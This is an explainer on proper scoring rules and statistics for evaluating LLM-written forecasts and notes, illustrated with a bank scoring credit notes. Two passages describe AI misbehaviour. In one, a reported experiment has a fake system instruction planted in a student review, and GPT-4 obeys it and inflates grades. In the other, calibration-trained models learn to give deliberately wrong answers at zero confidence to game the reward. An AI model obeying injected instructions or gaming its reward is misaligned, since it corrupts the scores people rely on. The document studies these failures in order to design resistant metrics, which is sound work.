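Scoring text by counting its base rates and caveats will produce more of them without producing better forecasts. Any score that a developer uses to train a model, or a bank uses to choose a vendor, similarly encourages whatever raises it. The score should therefore not reward an author for writing something other than what the evidence supports. Statisticians worked out how to design such scores for numerical forecasts in the 1950s, but most attempts to do so for the meaning of prose date from 2024 or later.

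### What properness means

A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities. Formally, let $q$ be the probability a forecaster believes, $p$ the one the forecaster states, and $S(p,y)$ the penalty when the outcome is $y$ (1 or 0). The rule is proper if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\,S(q,y)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\,S(p,y)\quad\text{for every } p \text{ and } q.$$

A proper scoring rule is strictly proper if the two sides of the inequality are equal only when $p=q$. A rule that gives everyone the same score is proper but not strictly proper, and it is useless because it doesn't reward honest reporting.

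Two lines show that the Brier score is strictly proper:

$$\mathbb{E}\,S = q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = p^2-2pq+q$$
$$\phantom{\mathbb{E}\,S} = (p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when $p=q$. If a system's own estimate of Northfield's chance of a breach is 70%, its expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

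Some reasonable-looking scores don't reward honest reporting. One is the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, which Lehner and colleagues reported for their intelligence forecasts. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a difference of 0.42 if they report 70%, but only 0.30 if they report 100%. Forecasters can therefore minimize their expected average difference by rounding every forecast to 0% or 100%.

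LLM developers already train on text with a proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains that this score is popular because it is the only proper rule that needs just the probability of what happened. Other proper rules, such as the Brier score, also need the probabilities of all the alternatives, and there are too many possible texts to compute these. Shao and colleagues made the Brier score workable by applying it to one word fragment at a time.

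But all these scores apply to words rather than their meaning. They treat "A breach is likely" and "Northfield will probably break its loan terms" as different outcomes. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, point out that such training can rank "I don't know" below a wrong answer because the phrase is rare in the training text. A bank needs a score that applies to the claims in a note.

### A free-text answer with a confidence

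Some questions about a borrower don't have a yes-or-no answer. Suppose Northfield has a bond due in March 2027 and the bank asks how the company will repay it. The AI system might answer "with a new bank loan" and put its confidence at 60%.

If the Brier score is applied only to whether an answer is right, a system can exploit it by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence. A system that honestly reports 60% confidence has an expected penalty of 0.24, while one that answers "with lottery winnings" and reports 0% has an expected penalty of zero. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that LLMs trained only for calibration may learn to do this.

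The remedy is to charge an extra point for a wrong answer. With stated confidence $p$, the score is

$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}-(1-p)^2 & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ -(1+p^2) & \text{if it is wrong,}\end{cases}$$

where zero is the best possible. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* derives this from the Brier score for several outcomes, which adds up the squared errors over every possible answer. The derivation assumes that the forecaster gives probability $p$ to its own answer and zero to all others. If the answer is wrong, the forecaster was off by 1 on the true answer and by $p$ on its own, which gives $1+p^2$.

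If $q$ is the true probability that the answer is right, the expected score is

$$-q(1-p)^2-(1-q)(1+p^2) = -1+2pq-p^2 = (q^2-1)-(p-q)^2.$$

The best confidence to state is therefore $p=q$, which gives an expected score of $q^2-1$. This rises with $q$, so the best answer to name is the most likely one. If a new loan has a 60% chance and a factory sale 25%, the expected score with honest confidence is −0.64 for naming the loan, −0.94 for naming the sale, and −1 for naming the lottery.

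Damani and colleagues prove that the same construction works with any proper rule whose penalties are bounded, provided the reward for a right answer is large enough. It fails with the logarithmic score. Suppose a system gets one point for a right answer, minus the logarithmic penalty on its confidence. If it honestly reports 60% confidence, its expected score is −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores zero. The deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected score whenever the most likely answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

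Using the Brier version as a training reward improved an LLM's calibration on questions similar to its training questions. Its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only to answer correctly, and the two models were about equally accurate. Its calibration error was still 0.21 on other kinds of questions.

The rule favours vague answers, which is a problem for credit notes. "Northfield will raise the money somehow" might have a 95% chance of being true, so its expected score is −0.10, far better than the −0.64 for naming a bank loan. The question therefore has to specify how precise an answer must be. The rule also gives no credit for second choices. If the system thinks a loan has a 40% chance and a factory sale 35%, the bank would like to know both.

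### ElicitationGPT

A credit note usually makes several claims and often gives no numbers. Wu and Hartline designed a method called ElicitationGPT for text of this kind. They developed it for university courses in which students review each other's homework, with the instructor's review of the same homework as the reference. It works as follows:

1. An LLM reads all the instructor's reviews for one assignment and lists the points they make, such as "the base case of the proof is correct".
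2. For each instructor review, the LLM records whether it agrees or disagrees with each point. The share that agree is the prior for that point. If a review doesn't mention a point, the method counts this as agreement, on the theory that the instructor would have mentioned a problem.
3. The LLM reads the student's review and marks it as agreeing, disagreeing or silent on each point.
4. A proper scoring rule compares the student's marks with the instructor's, point by point, and the method combines the results.

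The rule for each point is V-shaped. Let $\pi$ be the prior, at most one half, and let $y$ be 1 if the point is true and 0 if it is false. Then

$$\text{agree: } \tfrac12+\frac{y-\pi}{2(1-\pi)},\qquad \text{disagree: } \tfrac12-\frac{y-\pi}{2(1-\pi)},\qquad \text{silent: } \tfrac12.$$

Higher scores are better here. When the prior is above one half, the formula applies to the opposite statement.

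Suppose the point in the Northfield note is "the borrower breaches a covenant within a year" and that one in five comparable borrowers does, so the prior is 0.2.

| The note | Score if Northfield breaches | Score if it does not | Expected score under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts a breach | 1 | 0.375 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5 |
| Denies a breach | 0 | 0.625 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 |
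| Is silent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An author who knows nothing beyond the prior expects 0.5 whatever the note says, so guessing gains nothing. (Wu and Hartline's definition for yes-or-no points appears to swap the scores for the two kinds of wrong answer. A denial would then expect 0.575 under the prior, and bluffing would pay. The formula above agrees with their more general account of the rule and passes the check.)

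An author who knows the outcome has an expected score of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.625, or 0.7. The rule also rewards surprising knowledge more, since a correct warning scores 0.5 higher than silence and a correct all-clear only 0.125 higher. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) showed in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* that, among rules with bounded scores, the V shape gives the strongest incentive to do the work on a single question. With a prior of 50%, finding out the truth raises the expected score by 0.5 under the V-shaped rule, but by only 0.25 under one minus the Brier score, which has the same range.

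### What the theorems guarantee

Wu and Hartline prove two results about authors who want a high score. The first is that these authors do best by accurately reporting what they believe. This result assumes that the LLM reads every text perfectly and that, on each point, the author knows either the truth or only the prior. The assumption about the author's knowledge is plausible for homework, because a student who has found the mistake in a proof can point to it.

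The other result holds even if the LLM makes mistakes. An author who hasn't looked at the homework can't expect to score higher than they would by writing "I don't know", even with text designed to confuse the LLM. However the LLM interprets the text, the resulting marks are unrelated to this particular homework, and under a proper rule such marks can't score better on average than the prior. The result doesn't cover an author who has looked at the homework and also tries to manipulate the LLM.

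Wu and Hartline compared this with asking GPT-4 to read both reviews and give a score. They added a fake system instruction to a student's review, demanding full marks, and GPT-4 complied. They then warned GPT-4 about such tricks and changed the instruction to ask for only a slightly higher score. In three courses, the average score rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from zero to one, and GPT-4 recognised the manipulation in only a tiny fraction of cases.

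They also tested whether ElicitationGPT ranks students sensibly. The data covered 628 reviews by 59 students in two undergraduate algorithms courses and one graduate mechanism design course. The table shows rank correlations between two benchmarks and students' average scores from the version of ElicitationGPT that performed most consistently.

| Score and benchmark | Algorithms 1 | Algorithms 2 | Mechanism design |
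|---|---|---|---|
| ElicitationGPT, with the instructor's scores for the reviews | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 asked directly, with the instructor's scores | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| ElicitationGPT, with overall course grades | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 asked directly, with course grades | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Instructor's scores for the reviews, with course grades | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

GPT-4's scores agreed better with the instructor's in the undergraduate courses, but ElicitationGPT's scores predicted course grades better than either GPT-4's or the instructor's. The samples are small. The mechanism design course had only 12 students, so a measured correlation of 0.59 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to almost 0.9.

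The version in the table scores only the two topics with the most points. Wu and Hartline added this filter because students can comment on a submission's length or clarity with little effort, and such remarks would otherwise count as much as finding an error in a proof. Without the filter, the correlation with the instructor's scores in the second algorithms course fell from 0.65 to 0.32. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 also lowered the correlations in the two algorithms courses, to 0.18 and 0.11.

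### Fitting a proper rule to what people value

A proper rule ensures that dishonesty can't raise an author's expected score, but it doesn't determine how much each point should count. In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) choose the weights by fitting the rule to human scores. Each point needs six numbers, one for each combination of the author's mark (agree, disagree or silent) and the truth. The method chooses the numbers that produce scores closest to the instructor's while meeting two constraints. The correct mark must score at least as well as any other for each possible truth, and silence must score at least as well as guessing in expectation under the prior.

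They tested this on the reviews from the two algorithms courses, which instructors had scored from zero to ten. The fitted rule had a mean squared error of 1.73, so it typically missed the instructor's score by about 1.3 points. Giving every review the average score had an error of 3.74. Averaging unfitted V-shaped scores had an error of 9.54, partly because they weren't adjusted to the instructor's scale. Correlation is a fairer comparison, and it was 0.72 for the fitted rule and 0.29 for the unfitted one. In one assignment they examined closely, the fitted rule gave more weight to whether the student had correctly judged whether the solution was right, and little to remarks about clarity.

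A bank could use the same method to find out which points in a note its credit officers care about, without adopting their preference for confident or well-written prose. It would need more data than the courses had, which was about 23 reviews per assignment. With six adjustable numbers for each point, a rule fitted to so few reviews can easily pick up noise, so the bank should test the fitted rule on later notes.

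Lu and colleagues also give a version of the honesty guarantee that holds even if the LLM sometimes misreads the author's view on a point, as long as it does so less than half the time. The LLM must still read the reference texts correctly.

### Metrics based on shared information

Another approach doesn't need a list of points with priors. It measures how much a text reveals about its reference, using mutual information, a measure of how far two things depend on each other. In one version, for a text $X$ and a reference $Y$, it is

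$$I(X;Y)=\tfrac12\sum_{x,y}\big|P(x,y)-P(x)P(y)\big|.$$

Suppose 20 of 100 borrowers breach a covenant, and the AI system's notes warn about 20 borrowers, of whom 15 breach. If the warnings were unrelated to the breaches, about four of those 20 would breach. The difference is 11 borrowers in 100, and it is the same size for each of the four combinations of warning and outcome. The absolute differences add up to 0.44, and the mutual information is half that, 0.22.

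Mutual information is useful because rewording a text can't raise it. By the data-processing inequality, if someone turns $X$ into a new text $X'$ without further access to $Y$, then $I(X';Y)\le I(X;Y)$. Deleting half the warnings at random reduces mutual information from 0.22 to 0.11, and warning about every borrower reduces it to zero.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the text is true, though. If the system warned about the 80 borrowers it now calls safe and called the other 20 safe, the mutual information would still be 0.22, because a reader who knew about the reversal could recover all the information. A practical metric therefore also has to check that the text agrees with the reference.

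*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares several such metrics with LLM judges, which are LLMs that score a text against its reference. Its new metric splits the reference into statements and uses an LLM to find the share that the text supports. It then subtracts the share supported in references from unrelated tasks. If the Northfield note supports six of ten statements in a later review of Northfield and one in ten statements about other borrowers, it scores 0.5. Remarks that would suit any borrower raise both shares, so they cancel out.

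Any metric used in practice only estimates mutual information, so the theorem holds approximately. If the estimate is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, no manipulation can raise the expected score by more than $2\varepsilon$. Since nobody knows $\varepsilon$, Xu and colleagues ran experiments on seven sets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions.

Some experiments made the texts less informative, for example by deleting every other sentence, reversing the verdict, or having an LLM write a new text from only an abstract or only a headline and first paragraph. A metric failed if its score did not fall significantly. Other experiments changed the texts in ways meant to raise the score without adding information, by rephrasing them, appending empty sentences, or making every claim more hedged or more extreme. A metric failed these if its score rose significantly. The table also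 gives rank correlations with human ratings for the four sets that had such ratings.

| Metric | Two sets of peer reviews | Summaries | Medical answers | Failures in 37 tests with degraded texts | Failures in 30 tests with manipulated texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: GPT-5-mini | 0.54, 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 5 | 19 |
| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51, 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 4 | 18 |
| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.46, 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 5 | 20 |
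| Judge: GPT-4o-mini | 0.49, 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 10 | 26 |
| Mutual information, word by word | 0.46, 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 5 | 7 |
| Mutual information, whole text | 0.29, 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 15 | 0 |
| Mutual information, by statement | 0.20, 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |

The judges agree best with people, but simple rewriting raised their scores in most of the tests. On one set of long answers, all four judges gave higher scores when an LLM had hedged every claim, and also when it had made every claim more extreme. These changes shift the stated confidence in opposite directions, so a judge of this kind could hardly test a forecast. The judges also sometimes preferred texts written from very little information. On the medical answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored answers written from weak context 1.18 standard deviations higher than the originals. A bank using such a judge might prefer a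 fluent note by an author who had seen only the first page of the file.

The choice of LLM doesn't explain the difference, because the metric that works statement by statement also uses Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed 20 manipulation tests as a judge. But zero failures is limited evidence of resistance to manipulation, because a metric that gave every text the same score would also pass all 30 tests. The whole-text metric's 15 failures on degraded texts suggest that it resists manipulation partly because it is insensitive. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that random variation in their metrics can hide real effects. They also used a fixed set of manipulations, whereas a model trained against the metric could search for new ones.

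### What carries over to forecasts

In all these experiments the reference was another text, usually by someone who had seen the same material, whereas the reference for a forecast is an event. This makes part of the job easier, because once a resolution rule has settled whether Northfield breached, the LLM only has to read the note. The guarantee against bluffing also carries over, so an author who knows nothing about Northfield can't expect to score better than by saying nothing, as long as the prior is right for borrowers like Northfield.

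The assumption that authors know either the truth or only the prior does not hold for forecasts, because nobody knows in June whether Northfield will breach a covenant next spring. Suppose the prior is 20%, and one analyst puts the chance of a breach at 25% and another at 95%. Under the V-shaped rule, the first analyst expects a score of 0.53 for predicting a breach, 0.50 for silence and 0.47 for denying it. Both analysts get their highest expected score by writing that Northfield will breach, because the rule rewards being on the right side of the prior rather than stating the right probability. A note that makes forecasts therefore needs a probability for each claim, from either the author or readers, and a scoring rule that uses it, such as the Brier score.

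A bank could still use a later text as the reference, such as the annual review a credit officer writes a year after the note. The points would then include events that nobody put on a fixed list. But like questions written from news, they would be biased towards events that happened. The officer may also have read the original note and repeated its language. And a loan file may not mention a problem because nobody checked for one, whereas a proof that an instructor doesn't comment on is probably fine.

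Mutual information by statement has a similar limitation. The LLM checks only whether the note supports a statement, so "likely" and "almost certain" may count the same. The metric could be useful for the narrower purpose of finding notes that would fit any borrower. If the Northfield note supports later reviews of other companies as well as it supports Northfield's own, it contains little that is specific to Northfield.

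### Omission, padding and easy claims

A proper scoring rule doesn't stop an author from choosing which claims to make. When a bank averages the scores of whatever claims it finds, that choice can affect the average more than the author's forecasting skill does.

The earlier system gave ten of 100 borrowers a 50% chance of a breach and the other 90 a 1-in-30 chance, for an average Brier score of 0.054. If it omits the ten risky borrowers, its average on the remaining 90 improves to 0.032 and every probability it reports is still honest, but the bank loses the ten warnings it most needed.

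One remedy is to score silence, as the V-shaped rule does. With the Brier score, a bank can treat silence as a forecast of the base rate, which was 8% in that example. The system that omits the ten risky borrowers then scores 0.072, barely better than the 0.074 of the clerk who writes "8%" for everyone.

Trivial claims, which inflate the share of correct claims, also improve an average Brier score. If an author adds nine routine claims that are each 99% certain to one honest 70% forecast of a breach, the expected average falls from 0.21 to 0.03. The bank can prevent this by scoring each claim on its improvement over the base rate. If the base rate is $b$ and the author honestly states $q$, the expected improvement is

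$$\big[(q-b)^2+q(1-q)\big]-q(1-q)=(q-b)^2.$$

A routine claim with a 99% base rate adds nothing when the author says 99%. A 70% forecast of a breach adds 0.38 when the base rate is 8%. The bank should sum these improvements over the base rate rather than average them, because an author could raise the average by leaving out claims with small improvements.

Adding up these improvements also tempts authors to make many claims. An author could predict a breach by March, by April and by May, and get credit for the improvement three times. A fixed list of questions prevents this. With open extraction, the bank could count related claims once and subtract a small penalty for each claim. With a penalty of 0.01, a claim raises the author's expected score only if the author's probability differs from the base rate by more than ten percentage points. Readers can then take silence to mean that the author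 sees nothing unusual.

Easy claims can still earn credit if the base rate is too crude. Suppose the bank uses 8% for all borrowers, but young companies breach 30% of the time. A system that writes "30%" for every young company would improve its expected score by 0.05 per claim without reading any files. The bank should calculate base rates for groups that anyone could identify from a borrower's basic details, so that only information from the file earns credit.

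Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if authors want the best expected score. If a bank runs a contest and only the winner gets the contract, honesty may not be the best strategy. Suppose two systems estimate that Northfield has a 70% chance of a breach, and the contest depends on that one event. If one reports 70% and the other reports 100%, the one that exaggerates wins seven times out of ten. The advantage shrinks as the number of independent claims grows, but a bank can avoid the problem by paying vendors according to their scores instead of their rank.

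## How many claims a verdict needs, and how grading errors distort it

A bank that has scored its AI system's claims still has to decide whether to keep using the system. The average Brier score isn't enough to decide this, because easy claims or a lucky year can produce a good average.

### Benchmarks on the same claims

The weakest baseline forecasts the base rate for every borrower. A regression on a few ratios from the borrower's accounts is a stronger one. It costs almost nothing to run, so a system that can't beat it gains the bank little by reading the file. To learn whether the system could take over some of an analyst's work, the bank needs forecasts from an analyst who had the same file on the same day. Before accepting a vendor's update, the bank also needs the old version's forecasts to compare with the new version's.

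Forecasters being compared have to forecast the same claims, because an average Brier score depends heavily on which claims go into it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 50 rare events, each with a 5% chance, and 50 coin tosses. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses averages 0.125. Another who knows only the base rate of the rare events but improves the score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10 and looks better.

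Using the same claims also makes the comparison more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and analysing the differences, since models tend to do badly on the same questions. The earlier system that singled out ten of 100 borrowers as risky beat the clerk by 0.0196 on average. The differences on single borrowers have a standard deviation of 0.144, so the standard error over 100 borrowers is 0.0144. The lead is only 1.4 standard errors, so 100 borrowers are too few to show that this system beats someone who reads no files.

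The simplest form of Miller's sample-size formula is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the true difference in average score and $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences on single claims. The two constants correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the system and the clerk, the formula gives about 420 borrowers. If they had forecast different borrowers, each would have needed about 1,660. Small leads need far more. If the regression scored 0.056, the system's lead would be 0.002, and with a standard deviation of 0.05 the bank would need about 4,900 borrowers to confirm it.

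### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split an average Brier score into parts. Suppose that $n_k$ of the $N$ claims have a stated probability of $p_k$, that a share $o_k$ of those come true, and that $\bar o$ is the share of all claims that come true. Then

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

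Discrimination measures how well the system separates riskier borrowers from safer ones. Statisticians usually call it "resolution", but the term is unrelated to resolving claims. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so no forecaster can change it.

| | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk, 8% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| System, 50% for the ten risky borrowers | 0 | 0.020 | 0.074 | 0.054 |
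| Same system, but 80% for the ten | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.074 | 0.063 |

A bank choosing between systems should look at discrimination first, because it can correct poor calibration itself but can't fix a system that doesn't tell borrowers apart. For the system in the last row, the bank can correct the calibration by reading 80% as 50%. A credit officer who acts on a single note depends more on calibration. If the officer cuts the credit line whenever the stated chance exceeds 60%, that system triggers ten cuts where a calibrated one would trigger none.

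*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows how calibration alone can mislead. One of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five front-runners wins, a rate of 20%, so the second forecaster looks badly calibrated at 10%, but has the better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099) and is clearly more useful.

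Small groups also exaggerate calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated system makes ten claims at 50%, the share that come true will typically miss 50% by about 16 points. The result also depends on how the validator groups the probabilities. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) applied the standard calibration test to one set of forecasts of Taiwanese credit card defaults. Depending on the grouping, the p-value ranged from 0, which is overwhelming evidence of miscalibration, to 0.91, which is no evidence of it. A bank should therefore choose the groups before it sees the outcomes.

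### A calibration test with correlated claims

Suppose a system makes 100 claims at 70% and 60 come true. If the claims are independent, the count has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100\times0.7\times0.3}=4.58$, so

$$z=\frac{60-70}{4.58}=-2.18.$$

A calibrated system would miss by this much or more about 3% of the time, so the bank rejects calibration at the usual 5% level.

Now suppose the claims come from ten reports with ten claims each. Claims in one report tend to succeed or fail together. If Northfield's largest customer leaves, the forecasts about its sales, its rating and its covenant may all be wrong. With $m$ claims per report and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two of them, the variance of the count rises by a factor of

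$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1+9\times0.3=3.7.$$

The 100 claims carry only as much information as 27 independent ones, so the standard deviation rises by a factor of $\sqrt{3.7}$ and $z$ shrinks to −1.13. A calibrated system would miss by at least this much about a quarter of the time, so the result no longer indicates a failure.

The bank can estimate the effect of correlation from its own data. Miller's clustered standard error does this by adding up the products of the errors for every pair of claims in the same group:

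$$SE^2=SE^2_{\text{independent}}+\frac1{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\neq j} e_{i,c}\,e_{j,c}.$$

In a calibration test, the error $e$ is the outcome minus the stated probability. On one reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, adjusting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error of an Anthropic model's score. The adjusted standard error is unreliable with only ten reports, so the bank would want several dozen.

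Outcomes for different borrowers are also correlated because the borrowers share an economy. If the correlation $\rho$ between any two borrowers' outcomes is just 0.02, then 250 borrowers in one year provide only as much information as about 42 independent ones. Adding more borrowers from that year can never raise that figure above $1/\rho$, which is 50 here. To learn more, the bank needs data from other years. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* likewise recommends several separate test periods, since a single event such as a presidential election can determine the answers to many questions.

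### Rare events

For rare events, the precision of a test depends mostly on how many of them happen. Suppose the bank wants at least an 80% chance of noticing that events are twice as common as the system states. It then needs enough claims for the stated probabilities to predict about twelve events:

| Stated chance | Independent claims needed | Years of notes on 250 borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 150 | 0.6 |
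| 2% | 600 | 2.4 |
| 0.5% | 2,400 | 9.6 |

These figures allow a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting that events are half as common as stated takes about twice as many claims. A one-year value-at-risk test often misses a doubled exception rate because it, too, has few events to count.

A clean record is also weak evidence. If the system assigns each of 100 borrowers a 1% chance of default and none defaults, the result is still compatible with a true default rate of almost 3%.

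### When the judge makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. Suppose instead that an LLM judge recognises 95% of the claims that came true and 80% of those that did not. Call these shares $q_1$ and $q_0$. If a share $\theta$ of the claims really came true, the judge will report

$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges:

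$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

If the judge reports that 60% of claims came true, the corrected figure is 0.40/0.75, or 53%.

The distortion is much larger for rare events. If 8% of borrowers breach a covenant, this judge will record breaches for 26%, because it wrongly marks a fifth of the other borrowers as having breached. A system that correctly estimates 8% will then score worse than one that estimates 26%.

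Even a low rate of random grading errors rewards hedging. Suppose 5% of the recorded outcomes are wrong and the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* calculates that a forecaster can then improve its expected logarithmic score by never assigning probabilities below about 9% or above about 91%.

The correction also adds uncertainty, because the bank has to estimate the judge's error rates from claims that people have graded. With $n$ machine-graded claims, and $m_1$ true and $m_0$ false claims in the human-graded set, the variance is approximately

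$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\hat\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\hat\theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

With 1,000 machine grades and 100 human-graded claims of each kind, the corrected 53% has a 95% margin of error of 7.0 points. The uncorrected 60% has a margin of only 3.0 points, so it looks more precise even though it is wrong. More machine grading can't bring the corrected margin below 5.7 points.

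If the bank used only the 200 human grades, the margin would be 6.9 points, so the judge has not narrowed it. Lee and colleagues found much the same with seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. Human grades alone gave more precise estimates in every case, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to matching that precision. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini improved precision.

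### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives a more precise estimate from the same human grades by combining them with the judge's grades on more claims. The bank picks 200 claims at random for people to grade, and the judge grades those 200 and another 1,000. Suppose people find that 107 of the 200 came true and the judge marks 120 as true. The judge's rate is then 6.5 percentage points too high. If the judge marks 60% of the other 1,000 claims as true, the estimated share that came true is 60 − 6.5, or 53.5%.

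A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta=\bar Y_{200}+\lambda\,(\hat p_{1000}-\hat p_{200}).$$

Here $\bar Y_{200}$ is the share that people called true, and the other two terms are the shares that the judge called true in each set. A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even when the judge is biased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out. The best weight depends on how closely the judge follows the human grades. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variances, which in this example produce the following margins:

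| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 machine grades, uncorrected | 60% | 3.0 points |
| 200 human grades alone | 53.5% | 6.9 points |
| Correction for the judge's error rates | 53% | 7.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 53.5% | 5.6 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight ($\lambda=0.65$) | 53.5% | 5.0 points |

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the gain as an effective number of human grades. With $m$ human grades out of $N$ claims, and a correlation of $r$ between judge and people, it is

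$$\frac{m}{1-r^2(1-m/N)}.$$

In the example, $r^2$ is 0.58, and the 200 human grades are as informative as 389 would be without the judge. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge becomes worthwhile at an $r^2$ of about 0.4 and isn't worth using below 0.2. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human grades for each system being compared, and warns against adjusting the judge's prompt on the same claims that will later be used to correct the judge's grades.

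Even when a judge agrees closely with people, its grades still need correcting. In one of Arawjo's simulations, the agreement score on yes-or-no grades was 0.81, where 1 is perfect, yet about 37% of tests on the raw grades found a difference where none existed. An agreement score does not show whether the mistakes favour one system. A judge that tends to count vague claims as true will favour the vaguer of two systems, even if it grades most claims correctly.

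Each correction depends on an assumption that can fail. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the human-graded claims resemble the rest. Suppose the bank reuses human grades from a year when 80% of claims came true. In that year the example judge's two kinds of mistakes cancelled out, so the method estimates no bias and leaves this year's 60% uncorrected. The error-rate correction would still give 53%, because it assumes only that the judge's error rates stay the same.

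A judge's error rates can also differ between systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Assuming the same error rates for both models made Gemma look 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. PPI++ with separate human grades for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 4.8. A bank is safest taking a fresh random sample of claims for each system and each period, and distrusting any result from a judge that does little better than guessing.

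To save money, the bank can have people check every claim that an LLM judge marks as true and only a random sample of the rest, then weight the sampled claims to represent the ones left unchecked. Suppose the judge marks 100 of 1,000 claims as true and people confirm 80. People also check 90 of the other 900, chosen at random, and find two more that came true. Each of those two stands for ten claims, so the estimate is 80 + 20 = 100 true claims, or 10% of the total. Because the 20 is based on only two claims, the true figure could be from about 8% to 15%.

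A bank can apply prediction-powered inference to Brier scores as well as truth rates. It calculates each claim's score from the judge's outcome, then adjusts the average by the mean change in score when human grades replace the judge's on the claims that humans also graded.

### Several texts from one prompt

An LLM can write a different note each time it receives the same file. Running it ten times on Northfield gives ten notes but only one outcome, so the bank can't count them as ten tests. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing LLMs, treats repeated samples as a cluster.

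Repeating each question does reduce the noise that comes from randomness in the model's writing. In one of Miller's examples, question difficulty ranges evenly from impossible to trivial. Averaging two answers per question then cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. More repetition can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature (the setting that controls randomness) just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

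The bank also has to decide whether to score each note's forecast separately or score their average. Suppose three notes put Northfield's chance of a breach at 60%, 70% and 80%, and it breaches. The notes' Brier scores average 0.097, but the average forecast of 70% scores 0.090. Averaging the forecasts first always gives a score at least as good. If the credit officer will see only one note, the bank should score the notes separately and average the scores, because scoring the average forecast would make the system look more accurate than the notes the officer receives.

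### Looking before all the results are in

Ordinary tests assume a sample size fixed in advance. If a bank runs a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points as results accumulate, a calibrated system has about a 19% chance of failing at least once. But testing only once, at the end, can miss a bias. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) gives the example of a weather forecaster who plans a test after a year. A strong bias in the first six months could go undetected if it reverses in the next six.

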